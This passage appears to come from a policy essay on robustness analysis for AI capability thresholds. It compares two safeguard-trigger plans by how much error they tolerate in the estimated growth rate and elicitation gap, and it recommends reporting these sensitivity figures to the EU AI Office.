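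With only two unknowns, a developer could skip the robustness figure and publish the conditions for failure. Plan A fails if e + 4r exceeds 2, and plan B fails if e + r exceeds 1.1. Readers could then use their own estimates of e and r instead of relying on the developer's guess. The robustness figure becomes more useful with ten or twenty unknowns, because few readers could make sense of the full set of failure conditions.

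On balance, the method is worth using as a stress test, to find out what would make a plan fail and which of two plans would fail at a smaller error. It is a poor basis for approving a model, because approval depends on whether the tolerated error is larger than the likely one, and nobody has the evidence to judge how large the error in the danger point is likely to be.

### Reporting the result

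A developer who uses the method should publish an analysis that shows how much depends on each choice. It should calculate the robustness for several estimates of the growth rate and the elicitation gap, including at least one from outside the company. It should set these estimates before the test, when it does not yet know which ones would be convenient.

It should also repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the errors. For the two plans, with a doubling time of 3.6 months and an elicitation gap of 0.5, the results are:

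| Errors allowed | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates, by the same fraction | 0.24 | 0.41 | B |
| Both, but not both at their worst together | 0.32 | 0.56 | B |
| Elicitation gap only | 0.78 | 0.64 | A |
| Growth rate only | 0.35 | 1.16 | B |

Plan B ranks first unless the estimate of the elicitation gap is much more doubtful than that of the growth rate. If both estimates can be at their worst together, plan A ranks first only if the fractional error in the elicitation gap is more than 7.5 times that in the growth rate.

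The report should then give the points at which the preferred plan changes. Changing one assumption at a time, plan B stops being the more robust choice if:

- the estimated elicitation gap is above 0.74 doublings
- the estimated doubling time is longer than 5.3 months
- more than 26 days pass between the start of a test and the start of the safeguards
- the danger point is below about 134 hours, with the triggers unchanged.

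Smaller changes can have the same effect in combination, such as an elicitation gap of 0.65 with a two-week delay. The developer should also list the conditions under which each plan fails outright, because a plan can rank first and still be inadequate.

These figures would fit in the report that signatories of the EU's Code already send to the AI Office. The office could act on some of these figures directly. For example, if a developer's plan depends on having safeguards running within 26 days, officials can ask for a rehearsal and time it.
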